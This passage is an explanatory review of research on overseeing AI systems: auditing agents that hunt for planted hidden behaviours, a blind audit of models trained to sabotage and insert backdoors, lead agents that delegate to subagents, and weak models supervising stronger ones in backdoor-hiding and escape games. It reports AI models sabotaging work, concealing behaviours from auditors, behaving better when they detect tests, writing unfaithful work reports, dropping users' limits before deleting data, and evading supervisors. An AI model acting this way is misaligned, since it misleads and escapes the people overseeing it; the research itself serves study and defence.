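Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, a model that had been told the planted behaviour read each tool's output and judged whether it would help an auditor. Some tools did well on such tests but did not improve the agent's results, a discrepancy the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. Some gap is to be expected, because a clue is much easier to recognise when you know the answer.

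Part of the problem is that agents don't use their tools enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never called it. Agents with prefilling often supplied words the target would probably have produced anyway. The scaffolded versions help because a single call produces dozens of varied attempts.

Tools can also distract the agent. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but they found withholding information to protect animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60. Steering models towards honesty also distracted agents, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

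Even an agent that looks at the right evidence may misread it. One model with a planted behaviour became more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour.

Testers therefore need to evaluate an auditing agent together with its tools, because their separate scores don't predict how well they will work together. They also need to evaluate the agent without each tool, since adding one can make the results worse. Where two tools reveal different behaviours, separate audits with one tool each may find more than a single agent using both. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap between how well a tool works alone and how much it helps an agent may narrow as agents become more capable, and Haiku 4.5 is far from the most capable model available.

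### From the first auditing agents to Petri

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, July 2025) introduced three agents with different auditing tasks. One had to find the goal that a model had been trained to hide, which three of four human teams had done. It succeeded in 13% of attempts and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

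That improvement is smaller than it seems. If attempts were independent, four of them would include at least one correct answer about 43% of the time. The researchers combined many more than four, so either the agents tended to make the same mistakes or the combining step discarded correct answers. The researchers had also used this challenge while developing the agent, so the results may overstate its ability.

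The second agent wrote tests for behaviours that a researcher had specified, and 88% of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third agent held hundreds of conversations, looking for anything concerning. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, also searches broadly. A researcher writes a short scenario, an auditing agent plays the user and simulates the tools, and a judge scores the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that models at the time were poor at inventing realistic scenarios, so people still had to supply most of the hypotheses. Early versions of the agent sometimes gave up after one refusal and sometimes pressured the target into misbehaving. Such pressure produces a false finding if the audit is meant to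 test what the model does unprompted.

When a judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85. Some judges also marked transcripts as misaligned, against the rubric's explicit instructions, to flag something else in them. Adding categories such as "disappointing" let them record this separately.

Later versions concentrate on realism, because a target that detects a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a classifier that makes the agent rewrite implausible messages. The classifier and better scenarios together roughly halved how often Claude models produced text saying they were being tested. But the new scenarios also made opportunities for misconduct less obvious. Some targets missed them, so a lower misconduct score may not reflect better behaviour.

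Anthropic handed Petri to the nonprofit Meridian Labs in May 2026. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes an add-on that tests a model inside the software it runs in when deployed, with the real system prompt and tools. According to Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri*, the company has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

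### A blind test of Anthropic's audit

Auditors of a new model don't know in advance what hidden behaviours it has, so they can't tell from their findings how much they missed. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) therefore tested a lightweight version of Anthropic's own audit on five models. They had trained three of the models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and the other two were benign. Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per model, and a researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs had two hours to review the results.

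The researcher classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. But the agent's summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

The agent had found evidence against the other two, and it almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts. The system lost this evidence when it combined the transcripts. For example, if 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for misconduct and the rest average 3, those 20 raise the overall average by less than 0.07, which is easy to miss when the benign models also behave erratically. The researcher identified the sabotaging models by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

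He missed one simple clue. When prompted with "The next time I'm deployed," one saboteur continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. This prompting method resembles text completion, the technique used by AuditBench's most successful tool.

The result is encouraging but narrow. Coin flips would classify all five models correctly about one time in 32, and the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide. The sabotage also spread to coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which made it easier to find. However, the benign models were more erratic than Anthropic's released ones, which made the saboteurs harder to distinguish. Treutlein and colleagues say that the agent alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if they had been compared with the released Sonnet 4.5.

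### Are planted behaviours a fair test?

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. In Sheshadri and colleagues' own experiments, the agent was also partly finding traces of how the behaviours were planted. Text completion worked best on models trained on documents, and user sampling exposed contextual optimism because the target imitated the users in its training conversations. A behaviour that developed gradually from many sources might leave no such traces.

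AuditBench could also make hidden behaviours harder to find than they would be in practice, because its models learned to conceal them. A model that came to flatter users by accident would probably not have been trained to deny it.

One reply is to plant the same behaviour by several methods, as AuditBench does. If a tool succeeds only on targets made by one method, its success probably depends on that method. This comparison exposes some artificial advantages, but Sheshadri and colleagues admit that they don't know which of their methods produces behaviour most like the problems of future models.

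Another reply is that auditing agents also find behaviours that nobody planted. Bricken and colleagues' third agent found that Claude 4 models could drift into a state that Anthropic calls "spiritual bliss". In AuditBench, a model that scanned 11,060 audit transcripts found an accidental fault in 20.3% of them, where the target finished its answer and then invented the user's reply. The researchers traced the fault to bad training data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. These discoveries show that automated searches can find natural faults, but not what share of those faults the searches find.

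Planted behaviours are better for rejecting an auditing agent than for approving one. An agent that misses most of the behaviours in one group of models has a demonstrated weakness, but one that finds them all might still rely on traces that natural behaviours don't leave.

### Specialised oversight assistants

AuditBench's agent was a general-purpose model with auditing instructions. Developers could instead train a model specifically for oversight. If they wait for general models to become good enough at supervision, the models that need supervising will have improved as well. Smaller organisations could also build specialised assistants without competing with the largest laboratories.

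Training auditing agents looks feasible because many discoveries in auditing are hard to make but easy to check. Finding a prompt that makes a coding assistant insert malware may take thousands of attempts, but checking that the prompt works is comparatively simple, and the check can serve as a training reward. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Chowdhury and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train agents to find prompts that elicit specified harmful behaviours.

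The approach is less useful when the finding is hard to check. Even an expert may not be able to tell whether a model has deliberately done poor research. One answer is to break such a claim into smaller ones that experiments can test, but nobody has shown that this always works. If another model does the checking, the assistant may also learn to produce findings that merely convince that model. Scoring predictions against measurements reduces this risk. For example, a description of what a part of a network responds to can be scored on how well it predicts when that part becomes active.

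If developers train the supervisee to stop whatever the assistant detects, it may learn to avoid detection while keeping the behaviour. AuditBench shows that this is possible, because its anti-confession training removed most confessions but left the behaviours in place. The researchers intended that result and included examples of the behaviour to preserve it, so AuditBench doesn't show how often this would happen by accident. Developers could keep the assistant's findings out of training, but they would then lose one of the main ways to fix the problems it finds.

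### What to test in an auditing agent

The failures above suggest four competencies that each need their own test. One is hypothesis generation, which a tester can assess by giving the agent a fixed set of evidence and asking what behaviour would explain it. The agent that mistook growing enthusiasm for sycophancy would fail this test, and more evidence might not help it.

Choice of evidence is the ability to pick questions whose answers distinguish between hypotheses. The tester can give the agent several plausible hypotheses, including the right one, and see whether its questions rule out the others. For example, when the hidden behaviour is contextual optimism, an agent that has already asked for feedback as a researcher from Anthropic learns more by asking as a researcher from another company than by asking as one from Anthropic again.

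A tester can test tool use by running the same agent with and without each tool and recording how often and how well the agent uses it. Scaffolding can make up for some weaknesses. If the agent works only with scaffolding, it probably needs help producing varied inputs.

AuditBench doesn't test whether an agent can judge when to stop searching. Every target model has a planted behaviour, and the instructions tell the agent to keep looking even if it is certain it has found that behaviour. A fair test would include models with no planted behaviour, let the agent report that it found nothing, and count false findings against it.

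The value of an empty report depends on how often the agent finds behaviours that are there. Let *p* be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a hidden behaviour, and *D* the agent's detection rate. If the agent never reports a false finding, the probability that the model has a hidden behaviour after an empty report is:

$$\frac{p(1-D)}{1-pD}$$

If *p* is 50% and the agent detects 86.6% of hidden behaviours, as AuditBench's agent did with its best tool on the easiest targets, an empty report lowers the probability to about 12%. At a detection rate of 22.2%, the average on the hardest targets, an empty report lowers it only to about 44%.

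## Lead agents that delegate work and use subagents' reports

A lead agent splits a task into parts, creates subagents to do them, gives each one instructions, tools and access to files, and combines what they report. Suppose a company asks why its online shop went down last night. The lead agent might have one subagent read the server logs, another review the day's code changes and a third listen to a recording of the engineers' call. Each subagent sends back a summary, and the lead agent uses the summaries to write the answer.

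The company sees only that answer, which may read just as well even if the lead agent gave the log reader permission to delete the logs, or left out the third subagent's warning that half the recording was inaudible. Testers therefore need to check how a lead agent delegates work and uses subagents' reports, as well as the final result.

Telling an agent it is in charge may not achieve much. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of agents that spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. One version of the prompt made one agent the CEO and told the others to take assignments from it, but this made little difference. The games were bad under every prompt, though, so the task may have been too hard to show the benefits of good leadership.

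### Six operations and one score

Xiong, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWARENA-TEAM*, test delegation with 41 scenarios from fields such as law, medicine and engineering. The scenarios contain 258 rounds of questions, and new files sometimes arrive between rounds and change the right answer. The lead agent can read only text and open only some of the files, so it can't do everything itself. The researchers divide its job into six operations:

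- Creation: write a subagent's instructions and choose its model, tools and files.
- Routing: send images and video to a subagent that can process them, and recordings to one that can process sound.
- Least-privilege access: give each subagent only the tools and files it needs.
- Scheduling: decide which subagents run at the same time or in the background, and whether to continue an old session or start a new one.
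- Workflows: write a short program that runs several subagents in parallel or in sequence.
- Integration: turn the reports into a correct result. A lead agent that merely passes on correct reports can still fail.

Every lead agent uses the same small pool of subagent models, so that none looks like a better manager just because it has better subagents. But this means the results depend on which subagents are in the pool. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that stronger subagents might make up for careless management, and that weaker ones might force even a careful lead agent to grant more access than necessary.

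A program checks the results without using a language model as a judge. It also calculates four management measures for each subagent and averages them. The ranges below exclude GLM-4.7-Flash, which did far worse than the other 11 models.

| Measure | What it counts | Claude Fable 5 | Range for 11 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool precision | Share of the granted tools that the subagent used | 76.4% | 67–80% |
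| Read-only compliance | Whether the lead agent kept editing tools from a subagent that only had to read | 98.8% | 92–99% |
| Workspace precision | Share of the granted files that the subagent opened | 49.2% | 37–49% |
| Routing accuracy | Whether an image or audio specialist opened material of that kind | 97.9% | 93–98% |

The overall score is the share of rounds completed correctly, *T*, times the mean of the four measures:

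$$\text{score} = T \times \frac{m_1 + m_2 + m_3 + m_4}{4}$$

Claude Fable 5 completed 74.4% of the rounds, so its score is:

$$0.744 \times \frac{0.764 + 0.988 + 0.492 + 0.979}{4} \approx 0.60$$

This was the highest score of the 12 models, ahead of Gemini 3.5 Flash at 0.54. The score partly reflects the work of another model, Claude Opus 4.8, which ran one security scenario alone and stepped in 124 times when Fable 5's safety filters blocked a request.

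Because the score multiplies the two parts, good management can't make up for failed tasks. But the management part varies little between models. Its mean lies between 0.76 and 0.81 for all 11 models covered by the table's ranges, while their task completion runs from 57% to 74%. The ranking therefore mostly reflects task completion. If Fable 5 had completed the same rounds but granted access to so many unnecessary files that its workspace precision fell to almost zero, it would still have scored about 0.51 and come third.

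Routing accuracy is also more lenient than it sounds, because text subagents automatically count as correct. A lead agent that never used an image or audio specialist would score 100%. Xiong and colleagues found that lead agents did use too few specialists, which lowers task completion but not routing accuracy. In one smart-home scenario, a lead agent took a humidity reading from a written transcript that was marked as unreliable, instead of having a subagent check the original recording.

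### Access that subagents don't need

No model's workspace precision reached 50%, so subagents typically received at least twice as many files as they opened. The extra access increased the damage a faulty or hijacked subagent could do without helping subagents complete more tasks.

Some surplus access is unavoidable, because a lead agent that can't open a folder doesn't know which file contains the answer. A subagent may need access to 20 files to find the right one. A workspace precision of 100% is therefore not a sensible target, and the benchmark doesn't include a careful human manager's score for comparison. It also counts every unused file equally, whether the file contains holiday photos or passwords.

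A lead agent can also grant too little access, which precision doesn't penalise. A separate measure counts how often subagents tried to reach something outside their permissions. Subagents averaged 0.48 attempts each under GPT-5.5 and 5.78 under DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the two models' overall scores differ by less than five points. These attempts could mean that the lead agent granted too little access or explained the task badly, or that the subagents strayed from their tasks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that tests of least privilege should count wrongful refusals as well as prevented attacks, and notes that researchers have no agreed criteria.

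That paper also points out that least privilege applies not only to the choice of tools but also to whether a step needs the tool at all, what the tool acts on, how much data it returns, and how much authority passes to a subagent. For example, a subagent may have a good reason to use email and still send a message to the wrong person. ClawArena-Team's precision measures wouldn't detect this error, because the subagent did use the tool.

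A lead agent can also drop the user's restrictions when it writes instructions for subagents. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, distinguishes the user's goal, which survives each handoff, from the limits the user set, which can weaken and disappear. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out old test accounts, but to check before deleting any with recent payments. The lead agent tells a subagent to "clear out the old test accounts", and the subagent deletes them all, including those with recent payments. Nobody attacked the system, and the subagent followed its instructions. File permissions might not prevent this, since the job requires permission to delete accounts. A tester can check for this failure by comparing the limits in the user's request with those in each subagent's instructions.

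### Delegating too much or too little

For some tasks, a lead agent is better off working alone. *MS-EVAL* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels 89 office tasks as needing subagents and 77 as not needing them. The under-delegation rate is the share of the 89 that the lead agent did alone, and the over-delegation rate is the share of the 77 for which it used subagents. The last column of the table gives balanced accuracy, which is 100% minus the average of the two rates.

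| Lead agent | Under-delegation | Over-delegation | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 65% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | 61% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol rarely missed a chance to delegate because it delegated nearly everything, while MiniMax-M3 mostly worked alone. None of the eight models was very good at distinguishing tasks it should delegate from tasks it should do itself.

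The labels are open to question, though, because the annotators didn't first establish that delegation made success more likely. They marked a task as needing subagents if its parts could run in parallel or if delegation would keep bulky search results away from the lead agent. When Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the annotators' plans, the model followed them closely and finished in fewer steps. But it succeeded about as often as a single agent, and its successful runs cost roughly three times as much.

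Whether subagents helped depended on the model. Kimi K3's success rate was 10.2 percentage points higher with subagents available than without them, and its cost per task was $0.40 lower. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell when it had subagents, and its cost per task rose by $4.20. Every model ran in Kimi-Code, a framework from Kimi K3's developer, so the framework may have suited Kimi K3 better than the other models.

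In more than half of the cases where a single agent had succeeded but the team failed, a subagent's failure carried through to the final result. The lead agent also has to notice when a report is wrong, because choosing the right tasks to delegate would not prevent these failures.

### Deciding which reports to trust

Lead agents appear to be weakest at combining results. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade ten lead agents separately on splitting up tasks, assigning them and combining the results. Combining consistently received the lowest marks, especially among weaker models.

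A false report can look well supported. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that unfaithful claims were common in a sample of reports and often appeared beside genuine edits and checks. In one case the tests had passed, but they didn't establish what the agent claimed. A lead agent that checks only for signs of effort or passing tests would probably accept such a report.

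Anthropic tested how well its models handle an unreliable source. An agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and nobody warned the agent. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them. Claude Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

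A second experiment required agents to listen to a lone dissenter. Four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive evidence was spread among individual agents. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly.

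Making an agent more suspicious might help it with the lying scout, but could also make it dismiss the colleague who knows something important. Anthropic therefore argues that raising or lowering an agent's general trust can't fix both problems. The four agents voted as equals, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about lead agents, which decide for the whole group.

### Three duties borrowed from human institutions

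Xie and colleagues built RI-Bench to test what a lead agent does with subagents' reports. "RI" stands for role integrity, meaning that an agent carries out the responsibilities of its role when it uses material from those below it. The benchmark takes three such responsibilities from institutions whose rules assign them to the senior person and whose public records supply long, real cases.

| Duty | Lead agent's role | What the researchers plant | What counts as a failure |
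|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh | Chair at a machine-learning conference, deciding whether to accept a paper | Three vague reviews against the conference's real decision, and one detailed review for it | The decision follows the vague majority |
| Verify | Judge in a US Supreme Court case | A false fact in one side's argument, usually about the lower court's decision | The ruling repeats the false fact as true |
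| Relay | Chair of a UK parliamentary committee, writing a report | Two limitations on each of two witnesses' claims, such as a small sample | The report cites a claim without either limitation |

You often can't tell from an agent's final answer whether it did its duty. If three of four reviewers recommend a good paper, a chair that weighs their arguments will probably accept it, and so will one that only counts votes. Xie and colleagues therefore gave each chair the same paper and authors' reply with two different sets of reviews. In the control set, three detailed reviews support the conference's real decision and one vague review opposes it. In the other set, three vague reviews oppose that decision and one detailed review supports it. A chair that counts votes will change its decision between the two sets, while one that weighs the arguments has much less reason to.

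Xu's second runs exposed data leaks in the same way. Across 1,878 pairs of decisions, the chairs switched from the real decision to the vague majority 621 times and in the other direction five times.

The full study covers eight models and 12,392 episodes. In the median episode, the agent opened every file it had, so the failures generally don't come from unread reports.

### How often chairs follow the majority

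When the prompt gave only the role and the task, the chairs followed the vague majority in 48% of decisions. The rate ranged from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3. These are not error rates, because the conference's past decision is only a reference label and a chair could have good reasons to disagree with it.

To help separate the effect of the reviews from the chair's own opinion, Xie and colleagues ran a control in which the same models decided from the paper alone. The models disagreed with the past decision 31% of the time. With the reviews, chairs sided with the vague majority about 17 percentage points more often than their own reading of the papers would predict. For Opus 5, this excess was zero, so the 20% is not evidence against it. For GLM-5.3, it was 47 points. The comparison isn't perfect, because the chairs who saw only the paper also lacked the authors' reply and the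 detailed dissenting review.

Further controls suggest that the chairs could recognise a well-argued review but gave too much weight to how many reviewers were on each side. When two detailed reviews opposed two vague ones, the chairs favoured the detailed side more often than they would have from the paper alone, whichever decision it supported. But in a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, chairs followed a vague majority 28% of the time when it led by two to one, and 62% when it led by four to one. Removing the numerical scores from the reviews made little difference, so the chairs were responding to what the reviewers recommended.

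Following a majority can also be sensible, since agreement among several reviewers is evidence even when they explain their reasoning badly. In a pilot, two annotators examined the reviews of four papers. One judged the majority side better grounded on all four papers and the other on three, although both found that the dissenter's individual points were accurate more often. So some decisions RI-Bench counts as failures may be good judgement.

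As with a panel of judges, agreement among reviewers is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same errors. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all the reviews in the experiment, and a lead agent's subagents may also all run on one model.

The conference cases also included a test of a second layer of review, which did little to correct the first agent's mistakes. One agent wrote a recommendation, and a second agent with access to the same material made the final decision. With vague majorities, the second agent agreed with the first in 933 of 944 decisions. Even when it was instructed to override recommendations that merely counted votes, it agreed in 891 of 939.

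### False facts and missing caveats

Judges did much better, stating the planted error as fact in only 2.9% of rulings, and three of the eight models produced most of those. The true figure may be lower, since a majority of human annotators confirmed only five of the 15 cases they checked. However, the models may have remembered some of these Supreme Court cases from training, so a low error rate doesn't prove that they checked the record. The planted errors also concerned simple procedural facts, which are easier to check than a flawed legal argument.

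Most rulings stated the correct fact without mentioning that a lawyer had got it wrong. If a lead agent corrects a subagent's report in the same way, the reader gets the right answer but doesn't learn that the report was false, and may go on trusting that subagent.

Committee chairs had more trouble. When their duties weren't stated, 47% of the claims they cited lost both limitations, from 20% for Opus 5 to 65% for GLM-5.3-Flash. For example, a finding from a small survey in one region could end up in the report as a fact about the whole country. The human annotators disagreed widely about missing limitations, so these percentages are better for comparing models than as absolute failure rates.

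The measure also excludes claims that the chair left out. Opus 5 cited about 65% of the planted claims and GPT-5.6 Sol about 33%. A chair that omits a difficult claim can't be marked down for dropping the claim's limitations, but readers never see the evidence. A fuller test would also score omissions, at least of claims that the report needs.

### The effect of stating the duties

Xie and colleagues repeated the experiment with prompts that listed each role's duties, such as requiring conference chairs to decide independently and consult the dissenting reviews. The share of decisions that followed the vague majority fell from 48% to 28%. The share of cited claims that lost their limitations fell from 47% to 33%, and judges explicitly corrected the false fact in 25% of rulings, up from 9%.

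Lack of ability evidently didn't cause some of the original failures, much as Xu's monitors improved once they were told what to check. The remaining failures are harder to explain. The committee chair's list, for example, includes an instruction to distinguish uncertain evidence from established findings, but not one to keep each witness's stated limitations. A more exact instruction might have worked better.

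The longer prompts also changed decisions that didn't need correcting. In the control cases, where three detailed reviews supported the conference's decision, agreement with the reviews fell from 99% to 91%, and for GPT-5.6 Sol from 99% to 84%. When Sol saw only the paper, the longer prompt raised its rate of disagreement with past decisions from 35% to 43%, so the list of duties had changed how it judged papers as well as how it used reviews.

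Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often majorities mislead. Suppose, for the sake of illustration, that the past decisions were all correct, and let *q* be the share of cases with a misleading majority like the one in the experiment. Stating the duties prevents 20 errors per 100 misleading cases and adds eight per 100 others. It reduces the total only if:

$$0.20q > 0.08(1-q), \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.29$$

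If the majority is wrong in one case out of ten, the prompt would raise the error rate from about 6% to about 11%. Anyone who adds a list of duties to a lead agent's prompt should therefore also test the prompt on cases where the majority is right.

None of these agents could question the people whose reports they read, because the researchers had written all the material in advance. That kept the comparisons controlled, but a real lead agent can often ask a subagent for evidence, send back a vague report or assign someone else to check it. ClawArena-Team and MS-Eval use live subagents, but neither plants false or vague reports among the subagents' replies. A test that used live subagents and planted such reports could show whether a lead agent can tell when to ask questions.

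### Why a single score misleads

Xie and colleagues calculate one score by averaging, across the three duties, the share of cases in which the agent avoided the failure. The table gives results for five of the eight models when the duties were not stated. The last column gives each model's rank among the eight on a general capability index.

| Model | Weigh | Verify | Relay | Average | Capability rank |
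|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 3 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash have almost the same average but different weaknesses. On these figures, Sol would be the better choice for summarising medical studies, where caveats matter, and DeepSeek for settling disagreements between subagents. The average also makes every model look better than it is, because nearly all of them verify well. An agent that always failed to weigh and relay could still score about 0.33 from verifying alone.

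A higher average can also hide a duty that hasn't improved. When the prompt stated the duties, Qwen3.5-35B's average rose from 0.57 to 0.69, but its score for relaying slipped from 0.40 to 0.39. Someone who needed reliable caveats would have gained nothing. Setting a separate minimum for each duty, as in job analysis, would reveal the weak score.

General capability doesn't determine how well a model does on RI-Bench either. GLM-5.3 ranks third of the eight models on the index but last on RI-Bench. Eight models are too few to show that the two rankings are unrelated. The index also uses each model's best setting, while Xie and colleagues ran them all at medium effort.

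Even a score for one duty may depend on the software framework as well as the model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was given the same stated duties in two frameworks and tested on 20 especially difficult inquiries. It kept at least one limitation on 27% of the claims it cited in one framework and 69% in the other.

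## Supervising a more capable model

A company that has just trained a new model may trust only its older, weaker models to supervise it. Researchers call the difference in ability between supervisor and supervisee the capability gap. Supervision has to work despite this gap, so it matters how quickly the chance of success falls as the gap grows, and whether it has to fall at all.

### When checking is easier than doing

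A weaker supervisor may be able to oversee a more capable model because it only has to check the work. Finding two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are right. According to *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025), false claims can be easy to detect when they contain errors of syntax or arithmetic, contradict the evidence they cite, or conflict with a formal specification or a well-documented fact. A badly designed experiment may have none of these flaws. A reviewer might see what is wrong with it only after thinking of a better one, which could be as hard as designing the original.

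In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models solved difficult maths problems and checked each step of their own solutions. Each model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had got right when solving. This is a low bar, because a model that approved every step would agree with the human graders on exactly the steps it had got right, so its two scores would be equal. Each model also checked only its own work, so the comparison involves no capability gap.

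*Variation in Verification* (2025) tested how well models verify answers from weaker and stronger models, and found that the stronger models' wrong answers were harder to detect. Weak models often contradict themselves, but a strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so its solution looks sound. A supervisor that shares the supervisee's misconceptions, as judges often do, will miss even more errors.

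A supervisor that can do a task may still be unable to check another system's work on it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Sinha and colleagues in which language models often failed to show that a subtly incorrect program was wrong, although they could write a correct one themselves.

### Rating supervisors like chess players

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how supervision changes with the gap. They had 14 models play games in which one side supervises and the other tries to get past it, then gave the models Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If the supervisor's rating is *E<sub>S</sub>* and the supervisee's is *E<sub>V</sub>*, the supervisor's chance of winning is:

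$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_V - E_S)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. If the supervisor is 400 points behind, the exponent is 1 and its chance is 1/11, or about 9%. If it is 100 points behind, its chance is 36%.

Each model has separate ratings as a supervisor and as a supervisee, because a model can be good at catching deception and bad at deceiving. The researchers compared these with a rating of general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. So a 400-point gap in general ability doesn't mean a 400-point gap in a particular game.

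They assume that a model's rating in a game, *E*, depends on its general ability, *g*, in three stages:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_{low} & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_{low} + \alpha(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_{high} & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Below a general ability of *g<sub>1</sub>*, a model can't play the game at all, so small improvements make no difference. Above *g<sub>2</sub>*, it plays as well as anyone can, like a perfect noughts-and-crosses player. Between these plateaus, each extra point of general ability adds *α* points to its rating. Programs that the models wrote for a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

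The slope *α* can differ between the two roles. Suppose it is 0.5 for supervisors and 1 for supervisees. If both sides gain 100 points of general ability, the supervisor gains 50 points in the game and the supervisee gains 100. Supervision would then get worse even though the gap in general ability stayed the same.

### The four games

| Game | What happens | When the supervisor wins | Effect of greater general ability |
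|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers, the supervisors, try to identify a secret killer among them | The villagers vote out the killer in time | Both sides improved, supervisors faster |
| Debate | Two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds | The judge picks the right answer | Judges mostly improved, debaters didn't |
| Backdoor Code | The supervisee hides a malicious function in a program | The supervisor flags it, or the supervisee can't make one that works | Supervisees improved faster |
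| Wargames | A fictional company's AI tries to escape over five simulated months | A narrator, played by another model, decides that the AI did not escape | Supervisors improved, supervisees didn't |

Some of these results are weaker evidence about supervision than they seem. Stronger models won Backdoor Code more often because they produced more working backdoors, but their working backdoors were no harder to detect. The win conditions also don't penalise false alarms, so a supervisor that flagged every program would do very well. In Wargames, the ground truth is one model's opinion of a story it helped to write.

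Recchia and colleagues offer another explanation for the Debate result. The questions did not get harder as the judges improved, so the stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. In real use, more capable models will take on harder questions, so that advantage could disappear.

### Nested oversight

A large capability gap might be manageable in smaller steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model supervises one that is slightly stronger. If the supervision succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and supervises the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

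Suppose each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings. Let *G* be the total gap in general ability, *n* the number of equal steps, and *A* the supervisor's advantage in the game over an equally capable supervisee. The overall chance is:

$$P = \left(1 + 10^{(G/n - A)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

If the gap is 800 points and the supervisor's advantage is 400, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps, each has a 50% chance, so both succeed 25% of the time. Four steps give the best result, 33%, and eight give only 27% because there are more chances to fail. Without the supervisor's advantage, adding a second step lowers the success rate from about 1.0% to about 0.8%. Nested oversight therefore depends on supervision being easier than evasion for equally capable models.

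Engels and colleagues used their fitted lines to estimate the success rate across a 400-point gap in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game:

| Game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's result is barely better than chance, since a judge that guesses is right 50% of the time. It looks much better than the results of the other games, but players who act at random in those games almost never win.

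The estimates also assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the data. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so the largest gap the researchers could test was 274 points. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest supervisees beat the weakest supervisors barely half the time, so its 10.0% estimate comes from extending the lines. The calculation also assumes that neither side reaches a plateau, that failures at different steps are independent, and that a chatbot's popularity is a good measure of its ability. The researchers told the models to deceive, and a model that deceives without being told to might do so differently.

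A later paper, *Variation in Verification*, also finds that stronger supervisees' errors are harder to catch. But newer experiments on debate suggest that the size of the gap does not reliably predict whether help for the supervisor will work. None of this work fits the same curves to newer models, so the four percentages are still untested predictions.

Oversight might also have to succeed repeatedly. Engels and colleagues point out that if any failure causes a permanent loss of control, even a small risk adds up. At a 1% risk per month, the chance of having kept control falls to 50% after about 69 months.

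### How debate should help, and how to measure it

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a weak judge to supervise strong models. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and the judge decides which is right. A model that lies risks having its opponent expose the lie. The judge then only has to follow the argument, which may be easier than finding the error without help.

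Early experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears one model argue for a randomly assigned answer. Judges were usually more accurate after debates, but the comparison favoured debate because half the consultants argued for the wrong answer.

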